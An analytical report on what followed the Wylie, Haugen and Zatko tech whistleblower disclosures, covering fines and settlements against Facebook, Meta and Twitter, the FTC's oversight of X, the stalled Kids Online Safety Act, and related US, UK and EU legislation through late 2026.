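Experiments that ask people to cut back on social media have given conflicting results. In a month-long British government study of 13- to 17-year-olds, some participants limited each platform to 15 minutes a day, others stopped using the platforms from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and a third group removed the apps. Sing Tao Daily's *英研究指青少年限用社交平台 身心及家庭生活改善* (2026) reports that participants' well-being, sleep, concentration and family life improved. But *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that four experiments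 with more than 870 young adults found no improvement in mental health when researchers told participants to use social media for no more than 30 or 60 minutes a day. The vast majority went over their limit, so these experiments are good evidence that telling young adults to cut back doesn't help much, but weaker evidence about what would happen if they did.

Part of the dispute is over how large an effect must be to matter. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* describes an argument by the research group HLI that an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which many scholars would consider trivial, could still mean substantial harm across millions of young people. Simchon and colleagues make the same argument about political ads, and in both cases it depends on the small effect being real. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* (2026), a study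 of 12- to 15-year-olds in the English city of Bradford, estimated that a three-hour daily limit could prevent up to 13 cases of anxiety and depression symptoms per school, assuming that social media causes them. The researchers added that causation was still hard to establish without trials.

The courts have not resolved the scientific question either, since a jury decides one person's case and a settlement leaves the science undecided. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objected that experts had repeatedly rejected the science behind such verdicts. Meta later settled with 47 states and, in October, with another teenager mid-trial (Claims Journal, 2026). In November 2026 Manchester Metropolitan University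 announced a study of whether restrictions on under-16s affect their mental health, which may provide better evidence.

### What later events showed about Zatko's claims

After the hearing, Zatko answered written questions from senators. His answers, published as *Questions for the Record* (Zatko, 2022), are more precise than many of the headlines about him and show which of his claims he based on first-hand knowledge.

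| Zatko's claim | His basis for it | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About half of employees had broad access to systems and data | Every engineer received access to the live service on joining | Other employees told TIME that many of his security claims matched their experience |
| Twitter employed foreign agents | He said he had identified agents inside the company | A jury convicted a former employee of acting for Saudi Arabia, but over conduct before Zatko joined |
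| Twitter misled the FTC | Colleagues told him how the company answered questions | No public finding either way |
| Twitter could not reliably delete users' data | Internal measurements from 2021 | By his account, the French privacy regulator found a related problem |

The claim about access has the most support. Zatko wrote that engineers worked directly on the live service because Twitter had no separate test environment. He also wrote that several engineers had told him anyone with basic engineering access could work out how to post as any user. Twitter kept so few records that it usually could not tell who had looked at what. The TIME interviews broadly support this account, but no outside auditor seems to have published a count that would confirm "about half".

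A federal jury convicted the former Twitter employee Ahmad Abouammo of acting as a foreign agent in August 2022, two weeks before Zatko's complaint became public. The case proved that a foreign government could recruit someone inside Twitter, but it did not address whether the company was knowingly employing agents in 2021, the more serious part of Zatko's allegation.

In the written answers, he narrowed his charge that Twitter had misled the FTC. He said Twitter gave the regulator a very specific example of a fix and let it seem typical, which misrepresented the situation "without technically saying an outright lie". This could still be illegal, but would be harder to prove than a false statement. He also admitted that he learned of an alleged misuse of other people's intellectual property only days before Twitter fired him, and had no time to investigate.

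A trial over Musk's purchase of Twitter could have tested some of these claims under oath, but he completed the purchase in October 2022, before the trial, so the court never ruled on them. The agencies that received the complaint don't appear to have published any finding on its main allegations. The claims haven't been refuted, but they are mostly untested.

### Whether the corrections reached the public

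BNN Bloomberg's *Cambridge Analytica wasn't involved in Brexit campaign, ICO says* reported Denham's findings fairly accurately, but other reports overstated them. City AM's *Cambridge Analytica did not misuse data to influence Brexit, watchdog rules* reported that Denham had found no evidence of illegal activity, although her office had already prosecuted SCL for failing to comply with an order. The International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020) applied the finding to the American election as well, although Denham had said she suspected that data was misused there.

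Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complained about this misreporting, but wrongly said that informed people had never alleged a connection between Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns, although Kaiser had alleged one to MPs. Some specialists were still making the original mistake in 2024, when Simchon and colleagues wrote that Cambridge Analytica had been involved in the Vote Leave campaign. Denham had found that Vote Leave instead used AggregateIQ, a Canadian company with close ties to SCL.

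Some critics accepted Denham's findings but saw Facebook as the larger problem. Cobbe (2020), in *Behind Cambridge Analytica lay a bigger threat to our democracy*, agreed that there was no conclusive evidence against Cambridge Analytica, but argued that the consultancy had distracted people from Facebook's power and business model. On this view, Wylie's disclosure was valuable even if Cambridge Analytica's methods were weak.

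Facebook published its correction unusually early, with a rebuttal on 26 September 2021 and the annotated slides three days later, before Haugen had revealed her name. Six days after the slides came out, Cruz still quoted the suicide figures out of context. Most Americans polled by Leger that week said they believed Haugen's claims. More might have believed her without the rebuttal, but people had little reason to trust Facebook's reading of research it had kept private.

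There is no sign that the corrections did much to change the standing of any of the three whistleblowers, though no pollster seems to have tracked it. Wylie had already moved into the fashion industry when Denham wrote her letter. Haugen had not conducted the research she copied, so its flaws reflected on Facebook's researchers more than on her. The agencies that later hired Zatko wanted his expertise and did not have to decide whether he was right about Twitter.

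## Investigations, fines and lawsuits that followed

The penalties and settlements connected with Wylie's and Haugen's disclosures come to about $23 billion, nearly all of it from Facebook. Zatko's disclosure has led to no known penalty. Two months before he complained, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million for misusing people's data.

An investigation or lawsuit that follows a disclosure can have other causes, so it helps to ask what investigators were already doing, whether they cited the disclosure, and whether they would probably have acted without it.

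| Who brought the case | Main result | Amount | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Information Commissioner against Facebook | Fine, October 2018 | £500,000 | Data protection law |
| FTC against Facebook | Settlement, July 2019 | $5 billion | Breach of a 2012 order |
| SEC against Facebook | Settlement, July 2019 | $100 million | Misleading investors |
| FTC against Twitter | Settlement, May 2022 | $150 million | Breach of a 2011 order |
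| Users against Meta | Settlement, December 2022 | $725 million | Privacy and consumer law |
| Shareholders against Meta's directors | Settlement, July 2025 | $190 million | Directors' duties |
| A young woman against Meta and Google | Verdict, March 2026 | $6 million | Negligence |
| 47 states against Meta | Settlement, August 2026 | $17 billion | Consumer protection and children's privacy |

### The end of Cambridge Analytica

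Cambridge Analytica went out of business before any authority had punished it. On 2 May 2018, less than seven weeks after the story broke, the firm announced that it was closing and said the coverage had driven away virtually all its customers. Wylie's disclosure and Channel 4 News's footage of Alexander Nix evidently both contributed. The footage may have done more damage, since a client could more easily overlook a dispute about Facebook data than a chief executive boasting about entrapment. In 2020 Nix accepted a seven-year ban on running British companies. The ban was for offering unethical services, such as honey traps and campaigns to discourage voting, not for harvesting Facebook data.

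Closing also spared the firm from large fines. In January 2019 a British court fined its affiliate SCL Elections £15,000 for ignoring an order to give an American academic the data it held on him. In December 2019 the FTC ruled that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users, but by then the firm was bankrupt and the agency imposed no fine.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office began examining the political use of data in May 2017, after Cadwalladr's first articles and before Wylie went public. It fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the 1998 law that applied when Kogan collected the data. Facebook took in that much about every six minutes in 2018. A European law that came into force two months after Wylie's disclosures would have allowed a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, or roughly $1.6 billion. Facebook appealed the £500,000 fine, then agreed in October 2019 to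 pay it without admitting liability.

### How the FTC could fine Facebook $5 billion

The FTC could go much further because Facebook was already under a consent order, a binding settlement in which a company accepts a regulator's conditions. The agency usually can't fine a company the first time it deceives consumers, but it can seek a civil penalty for each breach of an order.

In 2012, Facebook accepted a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order that forbade it to misrepresent how much control users had over their information. The FTC had accused Facebook of telling users that they could restrict their information to friends, when the apps those friends used could collect it too. Kogan's app collected information this way in 2014.

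On 26 March 2018, nine days after the story broke, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Facebook. It later alleged that the company had broken the order in several ways, including by removing a warning about friends' apps from its main privacy settings page four months after the order became final. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and to accept a stricter 20-year order. The new terms included outside assessments, a privacy committee on the board, and regular certifications of compliance by Mark Zuckerberg.

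The five commissioners split along party lines. Both Democrats voted against the settlement because they thought it was too lenient. They objected that it protected Facebook's executives and left the company's business model unchanged.

Wylie deserves credit for only part of the $5 billion. The case also covered facial recognition and Facebook's use of phone numbers, which people had provided for security, to target advertising. Both issues were unrelated to Cambridge Analytica. But the FTC probably would not have opened the case in 2018 without him. The Guardian in 2015 and The Intercept in 2017 had described the harvesting while the 2012 order was in force, and the agency took no public action after either article.

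### Investors and users

The SEC's narrower case concerned what Facebook had told investors. The company had presented misuse of its users' data as a hypothetical risk, although its staff had known since 2015 that it had already happened. Facebook paid $100 million without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC relied heavily on Facebook's own exchanges with Kogan and Cambridge Analytica in 2015, so its evidence did not depend on Wylie, although he probably prompted its interest in the matter.

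Users' lawsuits against Facebook ended in a $725 million settlement. Almost anyone in the United States who had used Facebook between May 2007 and December 2022 could claim, whether or not Kogan's app had collected their data, because the lawsuits had grown to cover Facebook's sharing of data with many other apps and companies. Successful claimants received about $30 each.

Shareholders sued over Facebook's misleading statements, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling in that case led the company to appeal to the Supreme Court. The Court agreed to hear the appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it, so the investors could continue their suit. In a separate case in Delaware, shareholders argued that Facebook's directors had failed to make the company obey the 2012 order and had then overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. They sought $8 billion. The directors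 settled for $190 million on the second day of the trial, and the amount became public four months later.

### Haugen's complaints to the SEC

The SEC has announced no case against Meta based on Haugen's complaints. It normally keeps investigations confidential, so it may have looked into the complaints and decided not to act. Her lawyers had reason to be hopeful in 2021, since the agency had fined Facebook over its statements to investors only two years earlier. But the 2019 case was simpler, because Facebook had described a problem as hypothetical when it had already happened. Haugen's lawyers had to show that general assurances about safety were false and mattered to investors.

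Dave Yost, Ohio's Republican attorney general, made the same argument in November 2021, when he sued Meta on behalf of a state pension fund and alleged that the company had misled investors about its effects on children.

Haugen's legal influence came mainly through the states, which were already worried about Instagram. In May 2021, four months before the Facebook Files, 44 attorneys general asked Zuckerberg to drop a planned version of the app for children. In November, a bipartisan group of attorneys general opened an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people. Their announcements referred to recent reports, based on Haugen's documents, about the company's internal research.

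The investigation took two years. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court, while eight others and the District of Columbia sued separately. The states in the federal case accused the company of designing features to keep young people on its platforms, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

Families and school districts also sued. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who had represented asbestos victims, founded the Social Media Victims Law Center in late 2021 and has said that Haugen's testimony prompted him to do it. His firm became one of the most active in these cases.

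Both the states and the families had to get around Section 230, so they blamed design features such as endless scrolling and notifications rather than particular posts. Haugen had made a similar distinction before the Senate, but the lawyers would have needed it even if she hadn't testified.

### The trials of 2026

The first of the families' cases to reach a jury concerned a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable, awarded her $6 million and assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility. That month a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about children's safety, in a suit the state had brought on its own.

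A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta disputes the jury's finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. There appears to be no ruling on the appeal yet.

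On 26 August, state attorneys general announced that Meta would pay $17 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The deal settled claims by 47 states and ended a federal jury trial in California before Zuckerberg was expected to testify. The payment is more than three times the FTC's 2019 penalty, but because Meta had grown, it is a slightly smaller share of the company's annual revenue, at about 8% compared with about 9%.

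It is unclear how many of the exhibits in these trials were documents that Haugen had copied. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit can demand the company's records, so their lawyers could get the originals of anything she had leaked and much that she had not. Filings unsealed in November 2025 described an internal experiment, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. This evidence, which the plaintiffs obtained through the litigation, was more useful to them than a survey asking girls whether Instagram had made them feel worse. Haugen's documents probably helped most at the start, by showing lawyers and attorneys general that such research existed and roughly what to ask for.

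Without Haugen, the lawsuits over social media and children would probably have started later and focused less on Meta. The states' investigation of Meta cited the research she had leaked, and at least one important law firm exists partly because of her. But such lawsuits would probably have come eventually, because parents, researchers and politicians were also worried about Google, TikTok and Snap. Families sued TikTok and Snap too, and the best reason to doubt that Haugen was indispensable is Google's liability, since she had copied nothing from YouTube.

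### The FTC and Twitter before Musk

Twitter's legal history looks much like Facebook's, except that Twitter was penalized before its whistleblower came forward. The company had been under an FTC consent order since 2011, after hackers got into its internal systems. In May 2022 the government accused it of breaking that order by taking phone numbers and email addresses it had collected for account security and using them to target advertising, one of the things Facebook had done. Twitter paid $150 million and accepted a new order lasting until 2042.

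The *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) from X Corp., Twitter's successor, points out that the FTC based the structure of its 2022 Twitter order on Facebook's. Wylie's disclosure therefore had a small indirect effect on Twitter. Zatko's could not have affected the 2022 order, which took effect before he sent his complaint.

Zatko's complaint gave the FTC a reason to check whether Twitter was obeying its new consent order. The agency enforces the order partly through demand letters, which the company must answer under penalty of perjury. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023) records X's count of three letters in the five months between the consent order and Musk's takeover on 27 October 2022, including one sent that day. At least one was from August, the month Zatko's allegations became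 public. That timing is consistent with an inquiry prompted by Zatko, but also with ordinary supervision of a new order.

### After the takeover

By July 2023, the FTC had sent 17 more letters containing over 200 demands. It had also questioned five former employees under oath and wanted to question Musk. X argued that the agency was targeting him personally.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.’s Motion for Protective Order* (2023) gave a different explanation. Half the staff had left within weeks, including the executives in charge of privacy, security and compliance. Lea Kissner, the former security chief, said that about half of the security programme's controls no longer had anyone responsible for them. The company had moved servers between data centres without wiping them first, against its own policy, and had launched a paid verification service without the usual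 security and privacy review. Musk had also reportedly told staff to give an outside journalist "full access to everything at Twitter", but longtime security employees stepped in and the journalist never got direct access.

The department did not list Zatko's complaint among its reasons. This is only weak evidence that the complaint played no part, because the government was answering an objection to the FTC's actions since the takeover and had no need to mention a whistleblower. But the jump from three letters to 17 fits the layoffs much better than a complaint the agency had received in July. Zatko may have made officials quicker to worry about access to data, and Kissner testified that the cuts had delayed improvements to access and deletion, two areas where Zatko had described problems. The FTC would probably have investigated anyway, because so many of the people responsible for obeying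 its order had left.

X had a stronger argument against the FTC's questions about journalists. On 13 December 2022, FTC staff told the company to identify every journalist it had given access to internal documents and explain the purpose of that access. The staff named four journalists, including Matt Taibbi, who were reporting on the Twitter Files. The agency had a good reason to ask who could see users' private data, but it is less clear why it needed to know the purpose of the reporting. The demand made it easy for critics to describe a privacy investigation as an attack on the press.

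Republicans took up this criticism. In March 2023 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the FTC of harassing Twitter, and Musk called the FTC's conduct ["weaponization of a government agency for political purposes"](). X asked a federal court to end the order in July, on the day FTC chair Lina Khan appeared before the committee.

X also accused the FTC of pressing Ernst & Young, the accounting firm assessing its privacy programme, to find fault. David Roque, a partner at the firm, testified that he felt the agency was trying to influence the result before the work had begun, but said the firm resigned because X's executives kept changing and the company lacked the staff to support the assessment. The Justice Department noted that the firm's main contact at X had changed six times in two months.

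In November 2023 Judge Thomas Hixson ruled that he had no power to release X from FTC oversight, and he refused to spare Musk from questioning (Insurance Journal, *X Corp. Loses Fight to End FTC Privacy Oversight*, 2023). He did not have to decide whether the FTC had behaved well. The agency has not announced any penalty for breaking the 2022 order, and X says it has never violated the order.

### X's petition to end the order

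Under Democratic leadership, the FTC continued the investigation despite Republican criticism, but the 2024 election changed who ran the agency. President Trump removed its Democratic commissioners in 2025, and a Supreme Court ruling in 2026 ended its independence from the president, according to Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC*. On 15 May 2026 X asked the two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, to cancel the order or end it by the close of the year.

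X argues that the company that broke the rules no longer exists, that the order threatens free speech, and that its engineers should be building artificial intelligence instead of doing paperwork. It says compliance has cost nearly $17 million since 2022, and that a new outside assessor found no material breach of the order between May 2023 and May 2025. The petition exaggerates at least once. In it, X says it has answered more than 200 demand letters, but according to the court there were 17 letters containing more than 200 demands.

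A group of 12 states led by Iowa backed X's petition to scrap the FTC order, while privacy organisations opposed it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). Three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden, urged the FTC to refuse. In a letter of 22 July, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they pointed out that both the 2011 and 2022 orders had passed unanimously, and that the two Republican commissioners in 2022 had called the second an "excellent settlement". The FTC took public comments until 2 July and was due to vote afterwards, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026). It does not appear to have announced a decision.

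Attorneys general of both parties pursued Meta over alleged harm to children, but enforcement of Twitter's privacy order has become a partisan dispute about Musk. Zatko barely features in that dispute, and neither X's petition nor the senators' letter mentions him, even though Blumenthal questioned him at the 2022 hearing.

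## Laws that passed and laws that stalled

Five years after Haugen testified, Congress has enacted none of the main reforms she recommended. California, Britain and the European Union passed broad technology laws in that time, but the drafting of most of them had begun before she spoke out.

### The Kids Online Safety Act, 2022 to 2024

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is the bill most closely connected to Haugen's hearing. Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, who had led that hearing, introduced it in February 2022. Their account, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026), says the bill followed the Wall Street Journal's reporting and five subcommittee hearings. It doesn't name Haugen, though the reporting was based on her documents.

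KOSA's central provision is a "duty of care", which The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* describes as a legal obligation to act with reasonable caution to prevent foreseeable harm. Platforms would have to take reasonable steps against harms from design features such as endless scrolling or algorithmic recommendations, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). The bill would also make the strongest privacy settings the default for minors and require independent audits.

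The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act 28–0 in July 2022, but the full Senate did not vote on it that year or the next. In November 2022, more than 90 civil liberties, LGBTQ and other groups wrote to oppose it. The bill let state attorneys general enforce its duty of care, and the groups feared that a conservative attorney general would treat information about being gay or transgender as harmful to children's mental health. In February 2024, the sponsors rewrote the bill so that only the FTC could enforce the duty, and tied the duty more closely to platform design. Several LGBTQ organisations then dropped their opposition.

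On 30 July 2024 the Senate passed KOSA 91–3, in a package with an update to children's privacy law. Democrat Ron Wyden and Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee voted against it. Lee had told the Journal in 2021 that Haugen's documents spoke for themselves, so he evidently thought he could believe them and still oppose the bill.

Republican leaders in the House of Representatives then stopped it. A House committee approved a weaker version in September, but Speaker Mike Johnson and the majority leader, Steve Scalise, never brought it to a vote. Johnson said lawmakers had to be sure that the duty of care did not "open the door for violations of free speech", and he reportedly called the bill "overbroad". In December the chief executive of X negotiated new wording with the sponsors to meet this objection, and Elon Musk endorsed the result. Johnson didn't change his mind, and the bill expired with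 that Congress in January 2025.

Some supporters suspected another motive, because Meta announced a $10 billion data centre that December in Louisiana, the home state of both Johnson and Scalise. The timing looks bad, but it's weak evidence, because civil liberties groups with no stake in the data centre had been making the same free-speech objection for two years.

### Two versions in 2026

Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced the bill in May 2025. Blackburn told colleagues that it had 75 supporters in the Senate by August 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026).

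In March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a rival package, the KIDS Act, which contained a version of KOSA without the duty of care. The Washington Times (2026) reported that no Democrat voted for it. Democrats objected, among other things, that it would override stronger state laws. In June the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, reached a compromise with its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, that let states go further than the federal standard. The House passed the package on 29 June by 267 to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Guthrie used a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of the votes cast, so the package received 11 more votes than it needed.

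The House package would require "reasonable policies" against certain harms, such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs and alcohol, according to Roll Call. The Senate's duty of care also covers eating disorders, depression and anxiety, so the chambers are divided over roughly the harms that Haugen became famous for warning about. The unsettled science helps explain this division, because a regulator can identify a drug sale but would struggle to establish that a platform's design caused a particular girl's depression. John Perrino of the Internet Society, who takes no position on the bill, told The Record that the problem is who decides what is reasonable, and that the answer can change "from administration to administration".

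Blackburn called the House version "toothless". Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, argued that it would help social media companies claim in court that they have no duty to design against harms they knew about from "their own internal documents".

The Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version of KOSA by voice vote on 5 August 2026. Edward Markey, who had called Haugen a hero, warned that the government could use the bill against LGBTQ+ young people. In *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2026), he named the FTC under President Trump as the danger. The sponsors had moved enforcement to the FTC in 2024 specifically to calm fears of such misuse. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, reported that David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute was also worried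 about how officials would use the bill, objecting that it lets the government define protected speech as dangerous to minors.

The House and Senate have narrowed some of their differences. Besides the deal on state laws, House lawmakers accepted that a platform should be responsible for what it ought to know about a user's age, as well as what it actually knows. Josh Golin of the campaign group Fairplay told The Record that the two sides were "closer than we have ever been before".

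John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, decides whether the full Senate votes. Blackburn also sought the White House's support through a trade. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that the administration would back KOSA and two other measures, and in exchange Congress would override some state laws on artificial intelligence. Lawmakers, advocates and some officials resisted the proposal. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reported that Trump discussed it with Blackburn and Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, on 20 July but did not endorse it.

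By mid-November, supporters of online safety legislation were looking to the annual defence bill. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators had attached a measure by Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, rather than KOSA, which would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms. As of 5 December 2026, the full Senate does not appear to have voted on KOSA again. If both chambers don't agree on a text before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

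### Federal privacy law and researchers' access to data

Congress has not passed a general privacy law since Wylie's disclosure, and negotiators have repeatedly disagreed over whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53–2. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak, and the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, objected that it would weaken Californians' protections. Cantwell negotiated a replacement with a House Republican in 2024, but Republican leaders opposed it. House Republicans introduced two new bills in April 2026 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Duball reported that by July the main privacy bill was stuck in committee with no timetable.

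The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would make platforms give data to approved outside researchers. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, published a proposed text in October 2021, the month Haugen testified, and senators of both parties announced a bill that December. Persily had earlier helped found Social Science One, which arranged for Facebook to share data with academics voluntarily after the Cambridge Analytica revelations, but the results disappointed him.

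Wylie's disclosure unintentionally gave Facebook a privacy argument against sharing data with researchers. In August 2021 the company disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, and cited its FTC order as a reason. The FTC replied that the order did not require this.

Senators reintroduced the transparency bill in 2023. Children and Screens' *Policy Update January 2026* (2026) mentions a new bill on platform transparency and researchers' access, which suggests that they did so again around the end of 2025. The transparency bill does not seem to have reached a committee vote. Researchers who want data are also a weaker lobby than the bereaved parents campaigning for KOSA, one of whom, Maurine Molak, has flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times.

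### California and the other states

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to see the data a company holds on them, have it deleted and stop its sale. In the act's findings, the legislature cited the Cambridge Analytica revelations and said that news of the misuse of tens of millions of people's data had increased Californians' desire for privacy controls.

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had submitted the proposal before the scandal, in autumn 2017, for voters to decide at the November 2018 election. Facebook gave $200,000 to the campaign against it but withdrew its support in April 2018, a few weeks after Wylie's story. Mactaggart's side then handed in far more signatures than it needed. He offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable privacy law by 28 June, and it passed one with no votes against. Companies preferred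 this because legislators could amend an ordinary law much more easily than a ballot measure. Wylie probably improved the law's chances by making opposition embarrassing for Facebook.

State child-safety laws have had more trouble in court. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 required companies to assess how their products might harm children before launching them. Legislators modeled the act on a British code that predated Haugen's disclosures, and the act's findings cite that code but not Haugen. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued on free-speech grounds, and a federal judge blocked the law in September 2023. An appeals court agreed in 2024 that the assessments probably violated the First Amendment, because they required companies to judge whether content could harm children. The judge blocked the whole law again in March 2025, and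 California appealed.

Judges also blocked laws in Arkansas, Ohio and Utah that required age checks or parental consent for social media accounts. In *Wave of Federal "Online Safety" Legislation Hits Congress*, Sieff, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe five years of "largely failed" state regulation. They are not neutral, since their law firm represented NetChoice against California, and the record is more mixed than they suggest. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-verification law while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. A month later an appeals court allowed most of a California law on addictive feeds to take effect. Laws that restrict how a feed works seem more likely to survive in court than laws that require companies to judge content. Haugen drew roughly the same distinction for the Senate.

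### Britain and the European Union

Wylie's clearest effect on any statute was in Britain. In March 2018 the Information Commissioner had to wait several days for a warrant to search Cambridge Analytica's London office. Parliament was already considering a data protection bill, so the government added powers to demand information urgently and, in some cases, to inspect premises without notice. It also made destroying or falsifying evidence an offence. The bill became law that May.

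The Online Safety Act took much longer. The government proposed a duty of care in a 2019 policy paper and published a draft bill in May 2021, before the Facebook Files. Haugen gave evidence that October to the joint committee examining the draft. The committee, chaired by Damian Collins, drew on her evidence repeatedly in its report. The Act passed in October 2023. It requires platforms to assess and reduce risks to children, with fines for breaches of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

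The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, ten months before Haugen revealed her name. The proposal already required the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create and to give data to approved researchers, two things Haugen later asked Congress for. When the European Parliament invited her to speak in November 2021, Anna Cavazzini, a committee chair, said that whistleblowers like her showed how urgently the online world needed democratic rules. Negotiators agreed on the final text in April 2022. Its main ideas did not come from Haugen, though she may have made it harder to weaken. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data.

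| Measure | When drafting began | Official credit to the disclosure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Autumn 2017, before Wylie | Findings in the Act name Cambridge Analytica | In force since 2020 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Proposed December 2020, before Haugen | Parliamentary committee chair praised Haugen | In force |
| UK Online Safety Act | Policy paper 2019, draft May 2021, before Haugen | Joint committee's report drew on her evidence | In force |
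| Kids Online Safety Act | Introduced February 2022, after Haugen | Sponsors cite the Journal's reporting | Not enacted |

KOSA is the only measure in the table that legislators introduced after the disclosure that prompted it, and the only one that has not become law. Four cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a whistleblower can help a government finish a measure it has already started, while supporters of a new bill have to build a coalition after attention has peaked.

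### Protection for technology workers

The three whistleblowers had little to do with the best-known American law protecting technology workers who speak out. Ifeoma Ozoma and Aerica Shimizu Banks, two Black women who had left Pinterest, publicly accused it of discrimination in June 2020, despite having signed nondisclosure agreements. Ozoma then campaigned for California's Silenced No More Act with the state senator Connie Leyva, who introduced it in February 2021. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 7 October, two days after Haugen testified, which made the law and her testimony look more closely connected than they were.

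An earlier law already let people who settled sexual harassment or sex discrimination claims talk about what had happened. The 2021 Act extended this to other kinds of workplace harassment and discrimination, including those based on race. It also restricts clauses in severance agreements that stop people from disclosing unlawful acts at work. Washington State passed a similar law in 2022 after Chelsey Glasson, formerly of Google, and Cher Scarlett, formerly of Apple, campaigned for it.

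These laws would have done little for Haugen, whose documents concerned a product's effect on its users. California's law also applies only to agreements signed since the start of 2022, so it does not cover Sarah Wynn-Williams's 2017 severance agreement.

The European Commission proposed a directive on whistleblowers in April 2018, citing the Cambridge Analytica revelations, then five weeks old, among the scandals that showed why insiders need protection. It had been preparing the proposal since before Wylie went public. The directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches of EU law in fields that include data protection. Unlike the American law that did not protect the Boeing auditors, it can cover disclosures to the press, for example when the authorities have not acted on a report or the public is in imminent danger. Britain was leaving the EU and did not adopt the directive,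 so it would not have helped Wylie in London.

Zatko's disclosure does not appear to have changed any statute, perhaps partly because much of what he alleged was already illegal. The obvious response to lawbreaking is a regulator with more staff and tougher penalties, which doesn't necessarily require the kind of law a senator can take credit for. In July 2023, Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren did introduce the bill for a new technology regulator that Graham had mentioned at Zatko's hearing, but it got no committee vote.

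### Why the federal bills stalled

Blackburn and other sponsors mostly blame the industry's money. Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. A photograph in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) shows Mark Zuckerberg visiting Thune's office in March 2026, though it doesn't record what they discussed. But technology companies also lobbied hard in Brussels, where the Digital Services Act still passed, and they failed to stop 91 senators from voting for KOSA. Lobbying probably works best when a company needs to persuade only the few people who control the timetable, but its effect is then very hard to distinguish from those people's own convictions.

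Disagreement over speech explains more than the sponsors tend to admit. Objections come from left and right, the sponsors have rewritten the bill to answer them, and judges have blocked state laws on similar grounds. Yet Britain had this argument too. Its draft bill would have made platforms address content that was legal but harmful to adults, which Conservative critics called censorship. In November 2022 the government dropped those duties but kept the ones for children, and it later passed the rest of the bill. Britain has no First Amendment, but its government also had a majority in the House of Commons and could settle the argument by amending its own bill.

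In Congress, party leaders can prevent a vote even when a bill has overwhelming support, and this best explains what happened to KOSA in 2024. Leaders of both parties have done this. The Senate's Democratic leaders let KOSA wait for two years, and Pelosi helped to stop the 2022 privacy bill. The arguments about speech and state law are still needed to explain why the leaders objected.

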